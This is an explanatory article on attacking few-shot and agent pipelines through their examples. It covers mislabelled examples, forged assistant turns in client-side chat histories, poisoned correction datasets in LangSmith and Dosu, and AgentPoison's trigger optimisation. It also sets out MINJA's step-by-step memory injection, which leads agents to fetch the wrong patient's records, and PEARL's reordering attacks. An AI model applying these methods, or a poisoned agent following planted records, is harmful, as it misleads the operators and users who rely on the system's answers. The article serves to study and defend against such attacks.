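# Manipulating GPT models through the examples in zero-shot and few-shot prompts

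## What is a few-shot prompt, and who writes its examples?

A few-shot prompt shows a language model how to do a task by giving it a handful of solved examples. It usually starts with an instruction, followed by the examples (each an input paired with the answer the developer wants) and then the test input, which is the new text for the model to handle. A zero-shot prompt has the instruction and the test input but no examples. Developers use both kinds to turn a general model into a spam filter, a review sorter or a text generator without further training. The practice spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 as part of its GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") series.

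The examples influence the model's answers, so anyone who can write or alter them can influence the answers without access to the model itself. Researchers have tried this by giving examples wrong labels, by planting words in them that later change the answer, and by writing test inputs that look like more examples.

### A classifier made of text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) gets from there to prediction by the chain rule, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product:

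p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. A model that can estimate these factors can also write by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad evaluation of the trustworthiness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explains that both models produce text this way, from left to right. OpenAI further trained both models with human feedback to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but their output is still a continuation of the text they receive.

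A shop that wants to sort its product reviews might use a zero-shot prompt to ask the model to label a review Positive or Negative in one word, followed by the review: "Came a week late, but it's the best kettle I've owned." The most likely continuation is one of the two labels, which the shop's software then reads.

This review is awkward, because it complains about the delivery and praises the kettle, and the instruction leaves open which of the two should count. The shop could write a longer instruction. It could also put three examples in front of the review:

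| Example review | Label |
|---|---|
| "Boils fast and looks good on the counter." | Positive |
| "The handle snapped off in the first week." | Negative |
| "The courier lost it twice. The toaster itself is superb." | Positive |

The third example shows that a bad courier should not count against the product, a rule the instruction doesn't state. If someone changes the example's label to Negative, the prompt shows the opposite rule, even though the instruction is unchanged. Experiments are needed to show how far a model follows such a change.

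*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the term "in-context learning" for a model adapting to a task from the text it is given, with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted in its 2,048-token window. Wang and colleagues used 16 in most of their tests of tampered examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists why in-context learning works as a question worth exploring.

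Examples can convey things that are hard to put into an instruction, such as the form of the answer. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model has no indication that the answer is exactly one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations; several fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear. The zero-shot runs used a different layout, so they are not perfectly comparable with the others, but one example did worse than several in the same layout. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, scores rose less, from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

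According to Brown and colleagues, an advantage of zero-shot prompts is that they avoid spurious correlations, which are features that happen to accompany a label without being the reason for it. If both of the shop's Positive examples mentioned kettles, the model might become more likely to label a review Positive because it mentions a kettle.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, a study of attacks on classifiers of this kind, give the formal version:

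P = [t; D; x]

ŷ = the label y in Y with the highest M(y | P)

Here t is the instruction, D is the set of examples and x is the test input. The semicolons mean that the developer's software joins these three parts end to end into the prompt P. Y is the set of permitted labels, M(y | P) is the probability that the model M assigns to label y given P, and ŷ is the predicted label.

Suppose the model gives the kettle review a probability of 0.7 for Positive and 0.2 for Negative (the numbers are invented), with the rest going to other text. The classifier answers Positive. If someone then edits one example, changing D to D′, the model M and its weights stay the same, but the prompt is different. The probabilities may change to 0.3 and 0.6, in which case the classifier answers Negative. Editing t or x could have the same effect, because all three enter the calculation as one string and the formula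 has no term for who supplied each part.

Working systems approximate this rule in different ways. Brown and colleagues had direct access to the model's probabilities and compared those of the candidate answers, usually per token so that long answers weren't penalized. On three datasets, they instead divided each answer's probability by its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:", to correct for answers that are likely regardless of the question. Wang and colleagues let the model write its answer and read the label from the text. They counted refusals and labels outside the permitted set as errors.

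### Answers the model never gave

Chat models receive a prompt as a series of messages, each with a role. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, developer messages contain the application's rules, user messages contain what end users type, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. A developer can put examples in either of two places.

One place for the examples is the developer message, where the guide recommends putting them. The guide illustrates this with a review classifier much like the shop's, which has three product reviews and their labels set between tags. The other place is the conversation itself. The developer writes each example as a past exchange, called a simulated turn, with the review as a user message and the label as the model's reply. The shop's prompt would then contain three invented exchanges, written as if they had already happened,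 followed by a fourth review for the model to label.

Wang and colleagues built their few-shot classification prompts from simulated turns and labeled the replies "user-provided example responses" in their diagram of the layout. Their system message (an older name for the developer message) contained only the stock sentence "You are a helpful assistant". They put the task description in a user message because they were concerned that system messages had little influence on GPT-3.5.

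For classification, they set the temperature to 0 and allowed at most 20 tokens. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the same prompt produces the same or nearly the same answer every time. For text generation, they set the temperature to 1, allowed up to 150 tokens and didn't restrict which tokens the model could choose, because they wanted varied outputs that would show the worst a model might produce over many runs.

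Because OpenAI kept updating its models, *DecodingTrust* also used fixed versions, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, both from March 2023. Those models are now several generations old (the code samples in OpenAI's guide call gpt-6-astra), and according to the guide, even snapshots within one model family can give different results. The figures in *DecodingTrust* therefore describe the two versions it tested and are only weak evidence about later models.

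Simulated turns are still an ordinary feature of current products. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the interface keeps no memory by default, so the developer's software sends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic states that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject a prefill, which is an opening the developer writes for the model's next answer. That restriction applies only to the last message in the list, so developers can still use simulated turns.

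A model cannot determine from the text whether it generated an earlier answer. Producing an answer does not change its weights, so they contain no record of past replies. The role marker does not prove who wrote an answer either, because the application sets it. OpenAI (2024) states this in the first version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It also describes assistant messages as sampled from the model, which is usually true but not guaranteed. A "Positive" that the model produced yesterday and a "Positive" that a developer typed this morning are the same token after the same marker.

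A forged reply might be recognizable by its wording if it were long and out of character, but a one-word label provides almost no evidence of who wrote it. Wording is also unreliable evidence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style than from its role marker.

### Who controls which part

OpenAI's guide compares the developer message to a function in a computer program and the user message to the function's arguments, so the developer decides what happens and the user supplies the material. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly assigns a level of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. Under the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) expects its models to obey developers and users unless an instruction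 falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer reply.

Real pipelines involve more parties than this scheme has roles for. For example, a software firm might build the review classifier and sell it to the shop.

| Party | What they control | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the software firm) | The instruction, the list of labels, the layout and the code that assembles the prompt | Any part of the prompt, including which examples go in and in what order |
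| Business customer (the shop) | Its own labelled reviews and house rules, if the product accepts them | The wording and labels of the examples in its own prompts |
| End user (an employee who sorts reviews) | The reviews submitted, and corrections to wrong labels | The test input, and also the examples if the product reuses corrections |
| Author of the test input (a shopper) | The text of one review | That text, including lines that look like a further example |

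The shopper has the least control and the least reason to know that a model is involved, but the review reaches the model in the same string as the firm's instruction. The review is probably sent in a user message, since OpenAI described the user role in 2024 as both the place for end users' input and a catch-all for data. The same role can therefore include text from the employee, whom the model should obey within limits, and from the shopper, whose text it should only classify.

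Examples can also appear in the developer's instructions, which take priority over the rest of the input. OpenAI's guide lists examples of correct responses among the contents of those instructions. If the firm's software pastes the shop's labelled reviews into the developer message, they get the same priority as the developer's own text, whoever chose the labels. Whether an outsider's text can reach the developer message depends on how the product gathers its examples.

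### Measuring an attack

Studies of tampering usually report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the pipeline labels correctly, whether or not an attacker has poisoned (written or altered) the examples in the prompt. Attack success rate is how often the attack achieves its aim. Attackers want both to be high, because an operator has little reason to suspect a classifier that still labels ordinary reviews well.

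The second number has no fixed definition. Wang and colleagues use it for attacks with a trigger, which is a word, phrase or style that poisoned examples have linked to a label the attacker chose. They put the trigger into the test inputs and count how many receive that label, which was "positive" in their experiments.

He and colleagues start from recall. For a given class, recall is the share of its true members that the classifier recognises:

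Recall = (number of inputs of class y that receive the label y) ÷ (number of inputs of class y)

Their attack success rate is the recall on the clean inputs minus the recall on the same inputs after the attack. They chose this because some earlier studies counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, which excludes much of the test set when the classifier is weak. They also report a relative rate, which divides this difference by the recall on the clean inputs.

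The definitions can give different attack success rates for the same results. Suppose the shop's classifier labels 90 of 100 negative reviews correctly before an attack. After the attack, it labels 30 correctly and the other 70 Positive. The method of Wang and colleagues, with Positive as the target, gives an attack success rate of 70%. The method of He and colleagues gives 90 minus 30, or 60%, and the relative rate is 60 divided by 90, or about 67%.

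The scales also differ at the bottom. An attack that did nothing would score 10% on the first count, because the classifier already labeled ten of these reviews Positive, and zero on the second. The second score can fall below zero if the tampering helps the classifier. Refusals are also scored differently. If a model refuses to label a tampered review, the attack fails on the first count because the model hasn't given the target label, but succeeds on the second because recall drops.

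## How can an outsider's example get into a deployed prompt?

If the software firm types three examples into its prompt and never changes them, a shopper can't alter them. Many products instead gather examples while they run, by saving users' corrections, searching a database for past cases that resemble the new input, or letting an agent reuse records of its own work. Some products may also accept a conversation history from the user's browser. Each of these practices can let an outsider put an example in the prompt, but they differ in what the attacker must control and how long the effect lasts.

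### Corrections that become examples

Developers use LangSmith, a platform from LangChain, to monitor and test applications built on language models. It includes evaluators, which are prompts for having a language model score another model's output, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Evaluators make mistakes, so LangChain added a way to put people's corrections into the prompt as examples. Chase (2024), in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, presented this as an alternative to rewriting the instruction by hand.

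Suppose the evaluator gives a 0 to a customer-support answer that an employee considers right. LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* describes how the employee can open the score, change it to a 1 and add an explanation. LangSmith then copies the correction into a dataset created along with the evaluator. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, the new example's input consists of fields from the original run, such as the customer's question and the application's answer, and its output is the corrected score and the explanation. The copying takes a minute or two, and later runs of the evaluator can then include the example. By default, LangSmith puts five examples in a prompt, picking them at random if the dataset holds more.

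A false correction can therefore affect later scores until someone edits or deletes it, although in a large dataset it appears in only some of the prompts. To enter one through the ordinary interface, an attacker needs an account in the firm's LangSmith workspace. That account may have few restrictions, because LangChain gives every workspace member the admin role on the Developer and Plus plans. LangChain's *Role-based access control* describes a read-only viewer role, but only Enterprise customers can assign it.

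End users may also be able to add examples to a prompt. Developers can put feedback links in an application or an email, and anyone with a link can use it without logging in. LangChain's *Collect feedback with presigned URLs* lists a "correction" among the fields that the link accepts. Each link works for a single run and expires after three hours by default. The guide doesn't specify whether a correction sent this way reaches the evaluator's dataset.

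Someone who can't correct scores can still supply an example's input, because the input comes from the original run and can contain text that a customer wrote. When an employee corrects that conversation's score in good faith, LangSmith copies the customer's words into the dataset along with the new score.

Dosu, a product that labels bug reports and proposed code changes on the software-hosting site GitHub, used LangSmith to build a similar loop for a classifier. Its chief executive, Stein (2024), describes the loop in *How Dosu Used LangSmith to Achieve a 30% Accuracy Improvement*. When a user adds a label that Dosu missed, or removes one that Dosu applied, the software saves the change as a correction. A rule turns the correction into an example and records which organisation it came from. When the next bug report arrives, Dosu searches that organisation's recent examples for similar ones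 and puts the closest into the prompt. Stein calls the database an example store, and the term fits any database from which a pipeline picks examples for each new prompt.

Dosu searches by organisation, so a false correction at one company shouldn't affect another. Within the company, it may be hard to spot because labels follow local conventions. According to Stein, "enhancement" meant a new feature or integration at LangChain but an improvement to an existing feature at Dosu. The model learns these conventions from the examples, so it has no independent way to distinguish a malicious label from an unusual convention. How long the false correction lasts depends on which examples count as recent, which Stein doesn't specify.

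GitHub's permissions determine who can correct Dosu. Dosu's guide for open-source projects tells users to teach it by adding missing labels and removing wrong ones. People with GitHub's triage role can do both, according to GitHub's *Expanding REST API support for triage and maintain roles* (2020). GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends that role for contributors who manage issues but can't change the code. A stranger who reports a bug on a public project therefore writes the text of a possible example, while someone with more access chooses the label. To control both, an attacker has to get the triage role or persuade someone who has it. If a project gives the role freely to volunteers, more people can create examples than can change the code.

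### Why similarity search can pick the attacker's example

According to LangChain, developers typically put three to five examples in a prompt, and choosing them afresh for each input lets them come from a much larger dataset. A store can hold thousands of examples, and a poisoned one has no effect until the search picks it.

Many of these searches use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a model called an encoder produces it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, a study of attacks on agents' stored records, describe the usual procedure:

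1. The store holds pairs (k, v), where k is a past input and v is the answer that goes with it.
2. The encoder E turns each stored input k into an embedding E(k).
3. When a new input q arrives, the same encoder produces E(q).
4. The software compares E(q) with every E(k) by their cosine similarity.
5. It takes the K pairs with the highest similarity and puts them in the prompt as examples.

The cosine similarity is

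sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) ÷ (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(k)‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings leaves a number that depends only on their directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the kettle review from the previous section has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity is 0.96 to a stored review about a toaster that arrived late, at (0.6, 0.8), and 0.80 to a stored review about a broken handle, at (1, 0). If K is 1, the toaster review goes into the prompt.

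The formula does not include the answer v, so a wrong label doesn't lower an example's rank. An attacker can therefore write an input that closely resembles the reviews they want to affect and attach any label. To make the shop's classifier mislabel complaints about late kettles, they would submit wrong corrections to several such complaints. They may not need to know which encoder the shop uses, since a close paraphrase of the expected input should rank highly with any good encoder. Reviews of other products would mostly bring up other examples, so the errors would be concentrated in the kind of input the attacker chose.

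Keyword searches have the same weakness. LangChain's *Dynamic few shot example selection*, written while the feature was in beta, describes a search similar to BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The feature added new examples to the search index every few minutes. An attacker could try to get an example selected by copying distinctive words from the target inputs into it.

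The attacker's main obstacle is competition from honest examples. A poisoned example must rank among the top K, and if honest examples fill the other places, the model also receives the correct pattern. Experiments on agents show that this competition can matter a lot.

### Poisoning an agent's memory

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, usually with the help of software tools. Many agents save records of finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, describes the cycle with two equations:

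Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After each session, the system updates its memory using the record of that session. When a new request arrives, it searches the memory left by earlier sessions and retrieves material for that request. A bad record that enters the memory in session 5 is still there in session 6 unless the update removes it, so an attacker can act once and affect other people's requests for as long as the record survives. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker doesn't submit a request. The poison arrives in what the agent observes while it works, and the system may then write it to memory.

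In AgentPoison, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker has more access than that and can add a few records directly to the store. The researchers consider this realistic when a third party hosts the store or when it draws on unverified sources, such as Wikipedia pages that an attacker could edit. Each planted record contains an ordinary request with a trigger inserted, paired with a harmful action. A later request that contains the trigger should bring up the planted records, while requests without it should work as before.

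The method searches for a trigger z that solves the following problem:

minimise L_uni(z) + λ × L_cpt(z), subject to L_tar(z) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(z) ≤ η_coh

L_uni gets smaller as requests with the trigger move away from the clusters of honest records in the embedding space, and L_cpt gets smaller as those requests move closer to one another. The constant λ sets their relative weight. One constraint requires that the model be likely to choose the harmful action once it sees the planted records, and the other requires that the request still read naturally. The algorithm replaces one token of the trigger at a time and keeps the replacements that improve the result. Requests with the finished trigger land in a part of the embedding space where the planted records are almost the only neighbours. The planted records therefore face little competition from honest ones, and a handful can be enough.

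Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent with about 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and EHRAgent, which answers questions about health records by writing code. EHRAgent originally had only four records. Almost every attack they tried for comparison succeeded against a store that small, so they enlarged it to 700. They planted 20 records in the driving agent's store, 4 in the question-answering agent's, and 2 in EHRAgent's, which is less than 0.1% of each of the first two stores and about 0.3% of the third.

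On average across two language models and two types of encoder, every retrieved record was planted for 81.2% of requests with the trigger. The attack achieved its final aim, such as a collision, for 62.6% of those requests, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only 0.74%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure but not the 62.6%.

Even 62.6% may overstate what the planted records caused. When the question-answering agent ran on Llama 3 with one of the encoder types, an earlier attack called BadChain filled the retrieved examples with planted records for only 1.2% of requests. It never produced the target action after retrieval, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. Without an attack, the agent answered only 51.0% of the questions correctly, so many of BadChain's apparent successes were probably ordinary mistakes. Some of AgentPoison's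 72.5% success rate in the same setting may also be ordinary error. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) uses a stricter count. It runs each task with an empty memory and again with a poisoned one, and counts a success only if the agent acted safely the first time and took the attacker's action the second time.

### Getting the agent to write the poison itself

AgentPoison requires write access to the store, and someone must also put the trigger into the victim's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their method, MINJA, works for an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies, but it depends on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because agents need many records, and that if memories are separate, an attacker could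 hijack an account.

In one of their tests, the attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker can't write a record saying so, but can lead the agent to write one:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why A's data are now under B. The agent repeats this link in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question and its reasoning as a record.
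2. The attacker asks again with part of the explanation removed. The agent retrieves its earlier record as an example and supplies the missing part itself.
3. After several rounds, the attacker's question contains no explanation at all, but the agent's reasoning still begins with the false link. The saved record now pairs a normal question with a wrong line of reasoning.

When a real user later asks about A, the search finds these records because the questions are alike, and the agent follows their pattern. The agent wrote the answers in these examples, so checking only whether the model produced them would not reveal a problem.

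For each agent, dataset and model, Dong and colleagues tried nine pairs of victim and target terms, such as two patients or two products. They mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones, or 10 with 30 for the question-answering agent.

| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
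| Web shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. Attack success is the same share for later questions about the victim term. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged it had carried out correctly, which offers little protection if the user is the attacker.

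Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest records in three settings, and adding more weakened the attack most with MIMIC-III. Attack success there fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, compared with a fall from 95.6% to 88.9% with eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% in web shopping. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so honest records compete more closely with the malicious ones.

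In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA again on health records and found a much larger drop. Starting from an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of which contained correct answers to other questions about the victim, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. When they let the agent retrieve ten records instead of three and used four attack questions instead of two, success rose to 38% and 27.27%.

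These results show limits to MINJA's reach but don't refute it. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their attacker sent two to four questions, compared with fifteen in Dong and colleagues' study. Sunil and colleagues' agent also searched by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another), which favours records with nearly identical wording, whereas Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. But Dong and colleagues deliberately made the ordinary questions in their main test unrelated to the victim term, so these competed little directly with the malicious records. Together, the two studies suggest that a patient or product with few honest records of its own is the easiest target.

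Sunil and colleagues also expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital, where the memory would hold millions of records. But the size of the memory matters less than they imply, because the attacker's records only have to outrank those closest to the victim's question, and even a very large memory may hold few of those.

Planting a record also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. With Llama-3.1-8B and the six legitimate records, the injection rate was 99.95% but the attack success rate was zero. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of poison, a document disguised as an internal compliance memo. The agents saved the planted information in all 2,520 attack runs but didn't always act on it when they later recalled it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents that write and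 retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

### Forged turns in the conversation history

If the product lets users supply the conversation history, an attacker may be able to add examples there without needing a store. The developer's software usually sends the whole conversation with every request. If the developer keeps the history on its own server, the user can only add new messages. But if the user's browser keeps the history and sends it back with each request, the user can change any part of it, including the model's replies.

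If the shop uses a chat assistant to decide whether a complaint qualifies for a refund, a customer could edit the chat history to add three fake exchanges in which the assistant approved similar complaints. If the shop's server forwards the history unchecked, the model receives the fake exchanges with the same role markers as real ones.

The customer only needs to control their own browser, but this works only if the product trusts what the browser sends. The forged turns affect that conversation for as long as they stay in its history. They don't reach other customers unless the shop saves finished conversations as examples or memories, which could put the forged replies in other people's prompts.

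Anthropic's interface accepts simulated turns, as OpenAI's did in Wang and colleagues' tests, so it doesn't prevent forged replies. Whether a product's customers can forge one depends on how the product's server handles the conversation history.

### Experiments and real incidents

Chen, Dong, Sunil and their colleagues all attacked agents that they ran themselves, using research datasets. LangChain's and Dosu's documents describe how their products normally work, so the documents are evidence that corrections can get into prompts, but not that anyone has abused this.

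*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites real incidents involving Meta's customer-support chat agents as evidence that people can manipulate agents with false or misleading information. That is a broader claim than that someone poisoned the agents' examples. To show the damage when such information persists in an agent's memory, the paper cites an experiment, AgentPoison.

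## How much do the choice and order of honest examples change the answers?

The choice and order of a prompt's examples can change a classifier's answers even when every example is genuine and correctly labelled. Researchers showed this with GPT-3 in 2021 by shuffling a few examples or swapping them for others. Their results give a baseline for judging attacks that use false labels, and indicate what an attacker could gain by selecting or reordering honest examples, which would leave no false label to find.

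### Two biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights (the full model has 175 billion) on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled Positive or Negative. They drew ten sets of four reviews and tried all 24 orders of each set. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

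Zhao and colleagues trace much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the label that appears most often among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to give the one nearest the end of the prompt. After two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones, GPT-3 strongly favoured Negative. Recency bias could even outweigh majority-label bias. After three Positive examples and a final Negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews Negative, although only half of them were.

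A single example can lower accuracy in the same way. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics to choose from, the small model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's topic. The full-size GPT-3's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 79.3%, so the drop isn't a general property of GPT-3.

An attacker can exploit majority-label bias. Suppose the shop's classifier takes its examples from employees' corrections. An employee who corrects only the reviews wrongly labelled Positive adds nothing false, but all the stored examples are then labelled Negative. An honest employee could produce the same set by accident if the classifier made mostly that kind of mistake.

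### Correcting for the bias

The biases tend to shift the probabilities for all test inputs in the same direction. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave so many reviews a high Positive probability that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced frequent false positives. The model could still tell the reviews apart well enough that a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates this shift without labelled data. The software puts an input with no content, such as "N/A", where the test input would go, and records the probability of each label. It then adjusts the probabilities for real inputs:

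q = Wp + b, with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p lists the label probabilities for the real input and p_cf lists those for the content-free one. W is a matrix with the values 1 ÷ p_cf on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula just divides one list by the other:

q(y) = p(y) ÷ p_cf(y)

The classifier picks the label with the highest q. After one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a probability of 61.8% for Positive, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. Suppose the same prompt gives a real review 0.55 for Positive and 0.45 for Negative (these two numbers are invented):

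- Positive: 0.55 ÷ 0.618 ≈ 0.89
- Negative: 0.45 ÷ 0.382 ≈ 1.18

The answer changes from Positive to Negative. With two labels, the method amounts to moving the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618.

Calibration raised the small model's one-example accuracy on DBPedia from 25.9% to 61.6%. It added much less where accuracy was already high. For example, the full-size model's four-example accuracy on SST-2 rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. The method needs the label probabilities, so a pipeline that only reads the model's written answer can't use it in this form. It also applies the same correction to every test input, so it can't undo an effect that appears only with some inputs.

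### Good orders, bad orders

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied order in more detail. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on eleven classification tasks, mostly with four examples per prompt. For each task they drew five sets of examples and tried 24 orders of each. Cost limited them to two sets and 12 orders with the largest model. On SST-2, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%.

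Larger models often varied less, but not on every task. The full-size GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

An order that worked well with one model could fail with another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Between the two sizes of GPT-3, the correlation in the orders' performance was 0.05, close to zero. An attacker who wants a harmful order therefore probably has to test it on the model the target uses.

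Most bad orders made the model give one label far too often, so Lu and colleagues looked for orders that produced a mix of labels. They had the model write its own unlabelled test inputs, ran each order on them and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

where p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v. Entropy is highest when all labels come up equally often. Using the four orders with the highest entropy raised accuracy by 13% on average over using all orders. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 60% to 67.8% would count as 13%. The method suits tasks in which the labels really are about equally common. In a fraud filter, where nearly every input is legitimate, an even mix of labels would be a bad sign.

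Calibration also raised accuracy in these tests, but large differences between orders remained.

### Reordering as an attack

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, treated reordering as an attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They used two text-generation tasks, one a dialogue task and the other a set of "why" questions, with 100 test inputs each and two to six examples per prompt. They scored each output by its overlap with a reference answer. An attack succeeded if

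(μ − ω) ÷ μ ≥ δ

where μ is the average score over all orders of the examples, ω is the score with the attacker's order, and δ is a threshold. With δ at 50%, meaning that the score had to fall by at least half, trying every order succeeded for over 50% of the dialogue inputs and over 80% of the questions. A small network trained to propose harmful orders came close to these rates.

The figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could achieve, because the attacker chose a new order for each test input and both methods used the reference answer to find it. Six examples have 720 possible orders, and the worst of 720 outputs is likely to be poor even if most are fine.

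In most pipelines, the developer's code also sets the order of the examples, so outsiders can influence it only indirectly. If the code sorts retrieved examples by similarity to the input and puts the closest one last, an attacker can get an example into that position, which recency bias favours, by closely imitating the expected input.

### Honest examples from the wrong place

Correct examples can come from a different subject or population than the test inputs. To test this, Wang and colleagues put 855 multiple-choice questions about news from 2020 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*, first with no examples and then with five. The examples came either from the same news quiz or from exams in other subjects. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and refusals.

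| Model | Examples | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 73.45% | 10.64% | 15.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | News | 72.09% | 26.62% | 1.29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Machine learning | 63.55% | 20.78% | 15.67% |
| GPT-4 | None | 77.43% | 7.83% | 14.74% |
| GPT-4 | News | 84.41% | 10.01% | 5.58% |
| GPT-4 | Machine learning | 74.66% | 5.96% | 19.38% |

With news examples, GPT-3.5 almost stopped refusing to answer but did not answer more questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 87.34% to 73.03%. In effect, the examples replaced refusals, which an operator can notice and pass to a person, with wrong answers that look like correct ones. With the same examples, GPT-4 gained far more correct answers than wrong ones.

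Every example showed a question with an answer, which may have discouraged refusals. The examples' resemblance to the test questions probably mattered too, because GPT-3.5 refused about as often with the machine-learning examples as with none. Wang and colleagues' figures show that GPT-4's accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly with three of the five sets of examples, although they write that it rose with all five.

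Differences in style had a similar effect on GPT-3.5. On film reviews rewritten in Shakespearean English, it scored 64.56% with no examples, 67.70% with eight ordinary reviews and 74.20% with eight reviews in the same Shakespearean style. Matching the style made less difference to GPT-4, which scored 83.14%, 86.77% and 87.73% in the same three conditions.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues skewed the examples by sex. The models had to predict from a person's age, education, occupation and other details whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured the skew of 32 examples as the share of high earners among the men minus the share among the women. At a skew of 1, every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was. They tested the models on 200 people among whom men and women were equally likely to be high earners, and compared how often the models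 predicted a high income for each sex.

GPT-4's predictions differed by 0.10 between men and women with unskewed examples, 0.11 at a skew of 0.5 and 0.28 at a skew of 1. GPT-3.5's gap went from 0.033 to 0.026 and then 0.12. The harm therefore appeared mainly at the highest skew. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed it, because accuracy rose from 72.0% to 79.0% for GPT-4 and from 61.5% to 70.5% for GPT-3.5.

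Balanced examples could reduce a bias the models already had. Wang and colleagues used a second test group in which men were more often high earners (a skew of 0.5). GPT-4's predictions differed by 0.71 between the sexes without examples, and by 0.38 with 16 balanced examples. A perfect classifier's predictions would differ by 0.5 on this group, so a smaller difference isn't always better.

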